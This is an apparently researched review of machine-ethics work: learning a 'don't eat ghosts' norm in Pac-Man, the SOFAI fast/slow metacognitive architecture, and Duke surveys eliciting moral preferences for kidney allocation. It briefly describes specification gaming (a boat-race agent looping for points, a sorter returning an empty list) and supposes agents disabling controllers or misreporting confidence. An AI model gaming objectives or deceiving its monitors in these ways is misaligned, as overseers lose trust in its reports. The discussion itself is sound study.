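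Rossi and Mattei acknowledged that they did not know who should choose the principles, how a machine should keep up as a society's ethics change, or whether a system made of ethically bounded parts would itself be ethically bounded.

### Learning a limit from Pac-Man

Much of Rossi and Mattei's motivation came from "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want. In one example collected by DeepMind researchers, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In another, a sorting program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. A designer can't list every unwanted trick in advance, so it would help if machines could learn limits from examples of acceptable behaviour.

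In 2018, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, including Rossi and Mattei, tested this idea on the game Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The player gets 10 points for each of 97 dots, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses one point for every step and 500 if a ghost catches him. Swallowing one of two capsules makes the ghosts "scared" and slow for a short time, and he can eat them only then. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the norm, although the game rewards eating them, and the agent had to learn it from demonstrations alone.

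The agent first learned two policies, which are rules for choosing a move in any situation:

- The reward policy came from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which moves earn most. It averaged about 1,676 points over 100 games, against a theoretical maximum of 2,170.
- The constraint policy came from inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward someone seems to be pursuing from how they behave. After 100 demonstrations, the method gave eating a ghost a penalty about four times as large as the one for being caught. A policy trained on these inferred rewards averaged about 1,269 points, where 1,370 is the most anyone can score without eating ghosts, and it ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

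A controller then chose one of the two policies at every step. It was a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of a few options earns the most reward in which circumstances. It could observe only the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The researchers trained it on λ × (constraint reward) + (1 − λ) × (game reward), where each reward includes an estimate of future reward. With λ at 0 the controller always seeks points, and with λ at 1 it always obeys the constraint.

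The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. At moderate values, the controller learned to use the reward policy while no ghost was scared, since the agent could not break the norm then, and to switch to the constraint policy as soon as one was. An observer can see which policy the controller is using at any moment, although the policies themselves may still be hard to interpret.

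This is a neat result, but real norms would be much harder to learn. The demonstrations came from a program that the researchers had trained with an explicit penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, with 3% random moves to imitate human error. The learner was also given a list of four relevant features, including the number of ghosts eaten, so it had to work out how much that feature mattered, but not that a norm might cover eating ghosts. The sudden change near 0.22 is also a concern, because a designer who sets λ slightly too low gets an agent that has learned the norm but breaks it whenever doing so increases its reward. The hard constraints in the original Padova plan did not allow that trade-off.

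### When people think a rule may be broken

People do not want machines to follow every rule rigidly either. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the exceptions people make to the rule "no cutting in line". Rossi, Loreggia and Mattei worked on the paper with cognitive scientists from MIT and Harvard.

The study recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each read stories set in one of three places: a deli (12 stories), a queue for a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In the deli, for example, one customer needs to replace a soup spoon he dropped, one wants a refill of tap water, one wants to buy another soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. Participants said whether each person may skip the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off skipping would leave the queue-jumper, various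 people in the queue and everyone in it combined. They then rated what would happen if everybody in that situation skipped the queue, and how likely the situation was.

Joshua Greene had studied fast rule-following and slow calculation. Awad and colleagues added a second kind of slow thinking, which considers what people could agree to. They suggest that you may take some coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she would consent because she'll want some of yours another day. The question about everybody doing the same was meant to capture this kind of thinking.

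Approval of queue-jumping varied by degrees from story to story, which did not fit a simple rule. "Never jump the queue" would predict disapproval in every case, and "only if you don't want what the queue is for" would predict a clear split. Of the ratings participants gave, the one for what would happen if everyone jumped the queue was most closely related to their verdict. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect, so participants seem to have considered the burden on others rather than the person's gain.

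An ordinary CP-net can't represent this, because it contains only things people have preferences about. Awad and colleagues extended it to a "SEP-net" with three layers: the scenario (where it happens and why the person wants to skip the queue), the evaluations (such as harm to the last person in the queue) and the preference (whether skipping is acceptable). A direct link from scenario to preference represents a snap judgement, and a path through the evaluations represents deliberation. Location seemed to have a direct link, because verdicts at the airport differed strongly from those at the deli and bathroom, which did not differ detectably from each other.

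The team used significance tests to decide which links to draw. These tests can show that two variables are related, but they do not measure how well the finished network would predict a verdict on a new story, so they are weak evidence of the model's fit. Comparing every pair of the 25 stories on seven ratings also takes 2,100 tests, and about 105 would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if the reasons made no difference. The airport result is ambiguous too, because the airport stories involved mostly different reasons, which may explain the verdicts better than the location does. The broader finding that people make exceptions in a graded way, which a fixed list of rules would miss, is better supported. The team stresses that the study describes people's moral judgments and does not establish whether those judgments are correct.

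### Fast solvers, slow solvers and a controller

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction between fast thinking, which is intuitive and relies on experience, and slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes effort. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Grady Booch, Rossi and others proposed building AI systems with both. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), by Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, details the resulting design, SOFAI ("slow and fast AI").

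A new problem goes first to a fast solver, which uses past experience to produce an answer and a confidence level. A metacognitive part, which monitors the system's own reasoning, then makes a quick check. The system adopts the fast answer if it has enough experience of the situation, it is doing about as well as usual, and the confidence is high enough for the risk its designers will accept.

If not, a second check divides the extra reward expected from the slow solver by the share of the remaining time that solver would use. For example, an expected gain of 6 points for a quarter of the remaining time gives 24. The slow solver runs if this number exceeds a threshold and there is enough time. The system stores the outcome so the fast solver can draw on it later.

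Ganapini and colleagues tested SOFAI on ten random nine-by-nine grids. An agent had to get from one cell to another, and lost 4 points per move and 50 each time it violated a constraint, such as by entering a blue cell or moving in a forbidden direction. One move in ten, at random, did not go where the agent intended.

The slow solver used a psychological model of choice in which attention moves back and forth between criteria while a preference builds up. For example, a student choosing lunch thinks about taste at one moment and health at another, and each moment raises or lowers the appeal of every dish. On the grid, the two criteria were reaching the goal and avoiding penalties.

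Across 1,000 journeys per grid, the fast solver did badly by itself. SOFAI earned more reward in less time than either solver alone. It relied mostly on the slow solver at first, but used the fast one more often after about 450 journeys, because the fast solver could by then copy good moves from the slow one's record. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues published a journal version of the work, *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, in 2025.

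The gain in efficiency is convincing on this small task, but the evidence that SOFAI behaves in a "human-like" way is weaker. Ganapini and colleagues compared SOFAI's paths through the grid with paths produced by the psychological model, not by people. SOFAI also used that model as its slow solver, so some similarity was inevitable.

The experiment also provides little evidence about ethical limits. In the version the team reported in most detail, the slow solver took the constraints into account only after the agent had already violated many of them. That may be efficient when the penalty for a violation is 50 points, but it would be a strange way to treat a moral rule.

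### SOFAI with language models

The group next applied the design to automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, in *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023). In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), they adapted it to language models, using an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, as the slow one.

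Besides choosing between solvers, the metacognitive part now checks the language model's answer, lists the mistakes and asks for another attempt. If the language model still fails after a fixed number of rounds, or stops improving, the reasoning model takes over.

One of the two test problems was graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. The score was the share of connections whose ends had different colours, so three clashes among twelve connections gave 0.75, and a correct solution needed a score of 1. The other was repairing a program with a deliberately inserted bug, and the repaired program had to pass every test in a set.

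| Problem | SOFAI version | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs of 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Repairing Python programs | 70% | 37% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 73% | 40% |

The combined system was also faster on all three. When the language model failed, passing its failed attempts to the reasoning model helped with program repair but made graph colouring worse. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this is because a bug needs only a local correction, whereas one wrong colour may mean starting again.

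These differences are large, but the comparison favours the combined system. Its language model had up to 15 attempts and an exact checker. In program repair, the checker also revealed the correct output for a test that the program had failed. The reasoning model, working alone, had no such help. Both models also had only about eight billion parameters, so the results don't show that the leading reasoning models of 2026 would lose in the same way. It is safer to conclude that a simpler model with a reliable checker can beat a more elaborate model without one.

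Rossi has since connected SOFAI to her governance work. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, she predicts that companies will use combinations of agents, tools and reasoning systems instead of one large model. She presents SOFAI as a way to govern these combinations, since an auditor could trace which solver handled each decision. Such a record would help locate a fault, though it would not show why the solver went wrong.

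### Common ground with alignment research

Rossi's 2018 studies are probably her closest work since 2015 to alignment research, where specification gaming is a central problem. The Pac-Man team also used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's demonstrations and which Stuart Russell had helped to develop long before his own 2015 grant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later became a standard way to train language models, also infers a reward from people, but uses their comparisons of a model's outputs.

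The work doesn't address agents that might resist their limits. The Pac-Man agent can't disable its controller, hide from the controller that it has eaten a ghost, or influence the demonstrations it learns from. SOFAI's metacognitive part likewise relies on the fast solver to report its confidence honestly. These assumptions are reasonable for a grid or a small language model, but alignment researchers worry about systems for which they might fail. That worry motivated Benja Fallenstein's 2015 project on agents that accept correction.

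The version with language models is also limited as an approach to alignment because its success depends on a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a checker is easy to write for graph colouring, but nobody has one for moral judgements or for work too complex for people to evaluate, where a second look would be most valuable. The later SOFAI papers are mainly about accuracy and speed, and their experiments have little to do with ethics.

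It is uncertain how much alignment researchers have used this research. The clearest uses are in other fields. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of people's ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, cites *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, but it is a work of machine ethics. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) adapted SOFAI to motion planning, and *System Switch* (2026), on when a fast decision model should switch to slower reasoning, cited the original SOFAI paper.

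## Duke experiments on measuring moral preferences, 2018 to 2026

The Duke team's grant proposal depended on moral preference elicitation, which means asking people to judge moral cases and fitting a model to predict their judgements. An early model predicted 55% of ratings correctly. The team then wanted to show that such a model could guide a practical decision, and chose the allocation of donor kidneys. By 2018 it had an algorithm that allocated kidneys in simulation. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer have kept using kidney cases, but their later studies mostly examine whether people's answers are reliable enough for the method to work.

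### From choices to weights

A person who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, for example because of blood type. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade, so that each donor gives to the patient of another pair. The trades form loops. A loop typically has no more than two to four pairs, because all its operations must happen at once. Otherwise a donor could back out after his own patient had received a kidney. Finding the best set of loops in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so several countries use algorithms. Committees often decide how much priority these algorithms give different patients, and they set the numbers ad hoc.

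In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, the full version of the 2018 study, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to get the numbers from the public. With support from the Future of Life Institute's grant, they asked 100 people online to name four patient features that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people thought age ought to count, 53 named health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and 44 named general health. Dependants came fourth, with 18. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

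The team kept the top three features and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

The team used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from match results, to turn the choices into weights. The model gives each patient *i* a score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a randomly selected person prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

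| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | past cancer | 0.003 |

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first uses medical compatibility alone to find the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the set of that size whose patients have the highest total score.

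Suppose Ann has blood type A and her donor has type B, while Bob and Carl both have type B and donors with type A. Ann's pair can trade with Bob's or Carl's, but not both, so there will be two transplants and one man must wait. Bob is 70, rarely drank and is otherwise healthy, and his score is 0.070. Carl is 30, drank heavily and has had cancer, and his score is 0.036. Ann's score counts in either trade, so the algorithm gives the kidney to Bob, whose score is higher. If a different trade could save three patients, the algorithm would choose it even if all three had the lowest score. Freedman and colleagues had never asked anyone to weigh two patients against three, and they thought it would be wrong to use the scores that way.

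In the example, the algorithm would choose Bob every time he and Carl were tied, even though about a third of people would choose Carl, according to the model. The model's estimate of the share who would choose Bob is 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036), or about 66%.

Freedman and colleagues compared this algorithm with the standard one, which breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 simulations of five years each. Both found a match for about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm gave every type of patient roughly that chance, but the new one matched the highest-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed, so the order of the patients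 mattered much more than how strongly people preferred one to another.

This result helps the method, because errors in the scores do little harm unless they change the order. However, Freedman and colleagues did not recommend these weights for a real exchange. Their respondents were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, and a real system would need to cover more than two ages and involve patients, donors and surgeons. They also noted that human moral judgements are inconsistent "within and across individuals", and a model of the whole group's choices does not show how much of the inconsistency is within individuals and how much is between them.

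### When people would rather flip a coin

The kidney survey made people choose even if they had no preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when people may decline to choose. They gave 15 kidney cases to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, and the 62 in the other could also choose to "flip a coin".

The second group used the coin for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. If these people had simply lacked a preference, either ignoring their coin flips or splitting them equally between the two patients should have reproduced the forced group's result, in which 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. Ignoring the flips gives 89%, and splitting them gives 77%. The researchers rejected both assumptions about the coin flips, but their test appears to treat all votes as independent, even though each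 person cast 15.

They then proposed five reasons a person might choose the coin: the two patients seem nearly equal, they seem very different, both have weak claims, both have strong claims, or neither is better in every respect. In each model, a person scores every possible answer, and the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score.

In the "nearly equal" model, for instance, the score for choosing patient *i* is *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*), where *u* is how much the person values saving each patient. The score for flipping a coin is a fixed threshold λ. If λ is 0.5 and the person values both patients equally, they flip the coin 45% of the time. If *u* is 1 higher for the first patient, they flip the coin 35% of the time and choose the first patient 57% of the time.

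The team fitted the models to a larger survey with 132 people in each group, who each answered 40 questions about patients' ages, drinking and dependants. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the "nearly equal" model fitted best for 29, the "strong claims" model for 22 and the "very different" model for 11, although it is odd to flip a coin when one patient is clearly better. A neural network fitted best for 30 but did badly for many of the other people. The team had only 20 answers per person to fit each model and 20 to test it, so the results are weak evidence about why any individual hesitated, but better evidence that people hesitate for different reasons.

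The most worrying example for a system trained on forced choices involves two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most prefer to flip a coin when they can. A model trained on the forced answers would learn a strong rule against the heavier drinker that most people do not want applied. The kidney exchange algorithm would be especially prone to this mistake because it breaks every tie by the order of the scores, and a slight preference is enough to set that order.

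### The same question on another day

Researchers who use a survey, even one with a coin option, assume that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients to make the repetition less noticeable. After excluding people who had answered fewer than 300 questions, they had 19 participants in the first version of the study and 52 in the second.

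They measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient he or she favored more often in a pair. Someone who picked the same patient in eight of ten presentations was 80% stable, and the minimum was 50%. Stability was about 99% for the easy pairs, on which nearly everybody agreed. For the controversial pairs in the second version, it was 86% to 88%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

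These numbers imply less consistency than they seem to. A person who gives their usual answer to a case 86% of the time will give two different answers about one time in four when asked twice, because either answer could be the unusual one (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24). Researchers who ask only once can't tell whether they got the person's usual answer.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second version, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back, but did so in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, against 9.1 for the usual ones. The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients were in value according to the person's other answers. The study did not manipulate any of these factors, so it can't establish what causes people to change their answers.

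The instability is a problem for training because a model learns how a person trades off one feature against another from close cases, where the answers are least reliable. Everyone prefers a patient who will gain 20 years of life and has two dependants to one who will gain five years and has none, so a model learns very little from that answer. To learn how many years of life a person thinks a dependant is worth, it needs cases where that person is torn.

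Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed about new pairs of patients. In the second version they agreed 80% of the time, only six points more than models of different people. This gap is not quite a fair measure of how much more people differ from each other than from themselves, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so had far less data. In a more informative check, the team trained models on the answers of an imaginary person who always follows one fixed rule. These models agreed 89% of the time, which suggests that roughly half of the disagreement between sessions came from fitting models to too few answers.

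### Choosing which questions to ask

If people tire of answering questions, researchers can ask fewer and better ones. Active learning does this by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. For example, if someone has shown that she cares about dependants, the program might stop testing whether they matter and use its questions to measure how many years of waiting they outweigh.

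Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two such methods with random questions. They used simulated people, 50 in each condition, so that they would know the true preferences and could check how well each method recovered them. Most of the simulated people added up weighted features and chose the patient with the higher total. The researchers then violated the assumptions of active learning one at a time:

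- **Changing preferences.** Some simulated people changed their weights partway through, for instance by dropping every feature except the most important one. With five features, the better active method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions or did worse.
- **The wrong kind of model.** Some people followed if-then rules, or used information that the program did not have. The more their reasoning differed from the weighted sum that the program assumed, the smaller the advantage of active learning.
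- **Noise.** When people had fixed weights but made random errors on close calls, the better active method still beat random questions. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, it did so only if the variation was small.

Active learning does badly after a person's preferences change because its earlier questions were chosen to identify the old preferences. Random questions are less efficient when the early answers are reliable, but they do not depend on those answers. The simulations show that anyone who wants to ask fewer questions must first find out how stable the answers are, which requires repeating questions. They cannot show how often real people behave like the simulated ones, since the researchers decided how large the changes would be.

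### How people explain their choices

All these studies infer people's reasoning from their choices. In 2024 the group instead asked 20 members of the American public to explain their reasoning in interviews, which are reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). Each participant imagined being on a hospital committee, discussed which features of a patient should count, and then talked through three choices, each between two patients. The interviewers built the first choice around two features that the participant had called relevant. They took the other two from the stability study, in which many people had changed their answers to those choices.

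Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature a value that did not rise steadily. Some thought waiting time mattered only after five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Such a person would ignore the difference between one year and four but might decide a case on the difference between four and seven. A model that adds up weighted features has to treat these two three-year gaps as equal. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, or ignored some features to make a decision easier.

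People also used the same feature for different reasons. Some would give a heavy drinker lower priority for a kidney because he might not look after it, and others because they held him responsible for his illness. Both groups could give the same survey answers. But if the patient had since completed addiction treatment, the first group might change their minds while the second might not, and a model trained only on the original answers could not predict this.

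Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements or said that more information might change them. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

Twenty people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. People's explanations of their own choices can also be rationalisations, and asking for reasons may prompt them to invent a rule on the spot. The interviews still provide a plausible explanation of why simple models fail on hard cases. Some participants also changed their minds while thinking carefully about the problem, which makes it harder to dismiss every changed answer as an error.

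### Real change or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, November 2025), the group's largest study of changing answers, recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This confirms the 2024 result in a much larger sample. Most of the people who began the study dropped out or failed attention checks, so the general public may be less consistent than those who remained.

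The researchers split participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how much the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. This produced four groups:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | relied on fewer features |
| stable | unstable | 49 | relied on fewer features |
| unstable | stable | 55 | kept using many features |
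| unstable | unstable | 153 | kept using many features but changed their importance |

They then trained models to predict each person's choices. One used an adapted form of direct preference optimisation, a common method of training language models on people's comparisons of outputs. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no fixed prediction can always be right about someone who gives both answers to the same question.

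For the least stable group, the model's errors generally increased with the number of questions since training, so something about these people's choices was drifting. If their answers had only fluctuated at random around fixed preferences, the model would have made many errors, but no more after a week than after a day. The increase was statistically significant when the model had learned from the first, third or fourth session, and just missed significance for the second.

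Drift can still be bad for moral reasons unrelated to noise. The people who relied on fewer features might have grown bored and started taking shortcuts, in which case a system should learn from their early answers. Or they might have worked out what they really cared about, in which case it should learn from the late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, however many they collect, and that future studies need to ask people for their reasons. The interviews had shown that this is possible with 20 people, but doing it with thousands would be expensive, and the reasons might be as changeable as the choices.

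### Replies open to defenders of elicitation

A defender could point out that stability was about 99% in the easy cases. Boerstler and colleagues themselves accept that asking once may be enough where people have clear preferences, or where a system can tolerate some error. Many of the moral mistakes people fear from machines involve easy cases in this sense, and a system that got all of them right would be valuable even if it had to leave the hard ones to a person.

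As the team had argued in 2017, combining many people's answers also removes some of the noise. If everyone occasionally gives the opposite of their real answer at random, a 90% majority shrinks towards 50% but remains a majority, so the patients stay in the same order. The kidney exchange algorithm depended almost entirely on that order. This argument is strong for large majorities but weaker for small ones, such as a pair in the stability study where 53% of answers favoured one patient, and it fails if many people's answers shift in the same direction. Combining answers also can't help a tool meant to follow one doctor's values, and it may drown out minorities.

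Some instability may reflect harmless indifference. A person who finds two patients equally deserving can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without being inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the result matters to the patients. That is true, but it supports a fair lottery between them, which a system could run if the survey had let respondents choose a coin flip. So although the finding about indecision poses a problem for designers, they can also use it as a partial remedy.

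The most practical reply is to compare elicitation with what it would replace. Committees already set priorities in kidney exchanges without a systematic method, and nothing suggests that their members would give the same answers every day. A model trained on inconsistent answers still applies one policy to every patient, and if the model is simple, anyone can inspect that policy. The Duke studies never measured the consistency of doctors or committees, so they don't show whether a survey of the public would do better. They do provide evidence against asking people once and trusting the answer, and much of that evidence supports changes a designer could make, such as repeating questions, allowing people to abstain and asking for reasons.

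### Alignment in the papers and among their readers

The group has described its work as alignment for years, but what it means by the term has changed. In the 2020 kidney paper, aligning an algorithm with human values meant choosing priorities that the public would endorse. In 2025, Keswani and colleagues presented unstable preferences as a problem for AI alignment in general, and they listed reward hacking and existential threats among the failures that people attribute to misalignment. OpenAI, which had given the Duke researchers a grant, helped fund both the 2025 study and the 2024 stability study.

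Alignment researchers also ask the question in the 2025 paper. If a person's preferences change, a system that serves those preferences has to serve some version of them, and a system that can influence people might change their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and colleagues analysed changing and influenceable preferences in 2024, and Keswani and colleagues cite their paper among the calls for real data that the kidney study answers. The Duke experiments supply some of that data, though only on change over days, not on change caused by an AI system. Like Rossi's experiments, they do not address systems that might resist their designers.

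Most of the documented use of this work is by people close to the group. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused the Duke survey data and thanks John Dickerson, a co-author of the original kidney study, for an earlier version of its simulation. Rachel Freedman, the original study's lead author, had moved to Berkeley, where she went on to do alignment research. Dickerson is also an author of *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which gives language models the same kind of kidney dilemmas and builds directly on the studies of human indecision and instability. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also cites the kidney exchange study. These papers apply the group's methods to alignment questions, but they are weak evidence that the group's work has changed how alignment researchers in general collect human judgements.

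## The book Moral AI, AI as moral adviser and the OpenAI grant, 2021 to 2026

While running experiments at Duke on how people judge kidney cases, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg were also promoting the use of the results in an AI that would advise people on moral decisions but leave the decisions to them. They were pursuing the idea before OpenAI took an interest in it. According to a grant record, the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Schaich Borg $205,147 for a project running from July 2018 to August 2020, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*. She and Sinnott-Armstrong proposed to use algorithms to counter the ignorance, confusion and partiality that distort moral judgements.

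### An adviser for the surgeon at 3 a.m.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, set out the proposal most fully in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). They begin with a transplant surgeon who told them he was phoned at 3 a.m. after a kidney donor died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Hospital ethics committees work in better conditions, but their members rarely have time to read everything, and groupthink is a danger. Their values may also differ from those of the public, which pays for public hospitals.

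Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their precedent is an argument by US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who said in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They base their approach on ideal observer theory, which ties moral wrongness to the disapproval of an informed, rational and impartial observer. They adopt a cautious version, in which the observer's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong but does not make it wrong.

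In this method, researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They then clarify the answers, merge duplicates and add features from moral philosophy that respondents may have forgotten. New respondents check the list. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependants.

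As in the Duke kidney experiments, people then choose between patients, and machine learning fits a model to each person's choices. The new part is the correction of the model, which has a separate method for each kind of error:

- To reduce bias, researchers withhold features that people agree are irrelevant. Postcodes can still reveal race or wealth, so researchers also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients would get a kidney, and adjust the model if the rates differ.
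- To correct for ignorance, they give respondents different amounts of information and measure how the judgements change.
- To detect confusion, they vary the number of features on display, for example three, six or nine. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, overload may be the cause.

Suppose 60% of respondents prefer a younger patient to an older one, but only 40% do once they learn that the older patient will die much sooner without a transplant. The corrected model would predict the informed judgement, even for a surgeon who had not seen that information. If the prediction matched the surgeon's choice at 3 a.m., he could be more confident in it, and if not, he would have a reason to think again or call a colleague.

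Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the method "artificial improved democracy" because it starts from public opinion and then removes common errors. They think it could also guide legal, business and military decisions.

### Can anyone check the corrections?

The correction is the most interesting step and the hardest to test. Researchers can check a prediction of someone's actual choices against choices they held back from training, but nobody can observe what a perfectly informed and impartial surgeon would choose. Researchers have to assume that such a surgeon would respond to new facts as the survey's respondents did. The corrections can also conflict, since information added to correct ignorance may cause confusion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion is hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context, and that they had not tested all of these methods.

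They also hoped to correct for people's day-to-day inconsistency. The group's later data made this look harder, because a good correction would have to treat changes caused by tiredness differently from changes caused by reflection, and Keswani and colleagues could not distinguish the two using people's choices alone.

The same study gives some support to training an adviser on its user's own judgements. Models each trained on one person's answers predicted individuals better than a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on many people's pooled answers. But such an adviser doesn't provide an independent second opinion. If a surgeon has always undervalued older patients, and the survey's respondents don't regard this as an error, the model will repeat the mistake and make him more confident in it.

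### Objections to moral advice from a machine

Stephen Cave and colleagues warned in 2019 that people who depend on a moral AI may lose their skill at moral judgement and fail to notice when it is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that these dangers are overblown, that designers can reduce them, and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes would outweigh them. They compare the adviser to GPS, which drivers often rightly trust over their instincts. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because a driver soon notices when the GPS is wrong, while a surgeon who follows bad advice about which patient should get a kidney may never find out.

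The group's interviews about kidney allocation also give the worry some support. One participant told Keswani and colleagues that a computer could "do the cold math", which would let the participant follow its answer without feeling guilty. This is only one person's view, but it is the attitude that Cave and colleagues feared. Six of the 20 participants said explicitly that a human should make the final decision.

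James Grimmelmann of Cornell Law School raised a different problem when The Outline asked him about an earlier system that learned from public votes on self-driving car dilemmas. He said such a system is ethical or unethical in the same way as large numbers of people are. The 2021 proposal partly addresses this problem, because it tries to remove errors from people's judgements before using them. But it removes only what people themselves recognise as errors. In a society where most people thought a patient's sex should count, the survey would classify sex as a legitimate feature.

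Moral advice may also differ from other expert advice. According to Media Evolution's account, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people let an accountant do a calculation for them but seldom accept a moral verdict without thinking it through. This objection is strong against a machine presented as a moral expert, but weaker against one that predicts the user's own considered judgement. The second kind of machine would still have to provide reasons for the user to reflect on.

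Patients also need reasons for a decision. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, discuss a different proposal for an AI in clinical ethics, but their argument applies here too. They treat accuracy as only one of two goals of a good decision, and point out that an AI cannot itself take part in the human process of justifying a decision to a patient. They favour using AI to help people make these decisions, not to replace them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree, at least for the foreseeable future. Even so, the bioethicist Craig Klugman suggests in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* that the human clinical ethicist's role may disappear if hospitals can buy an ethics AI off the shelf.

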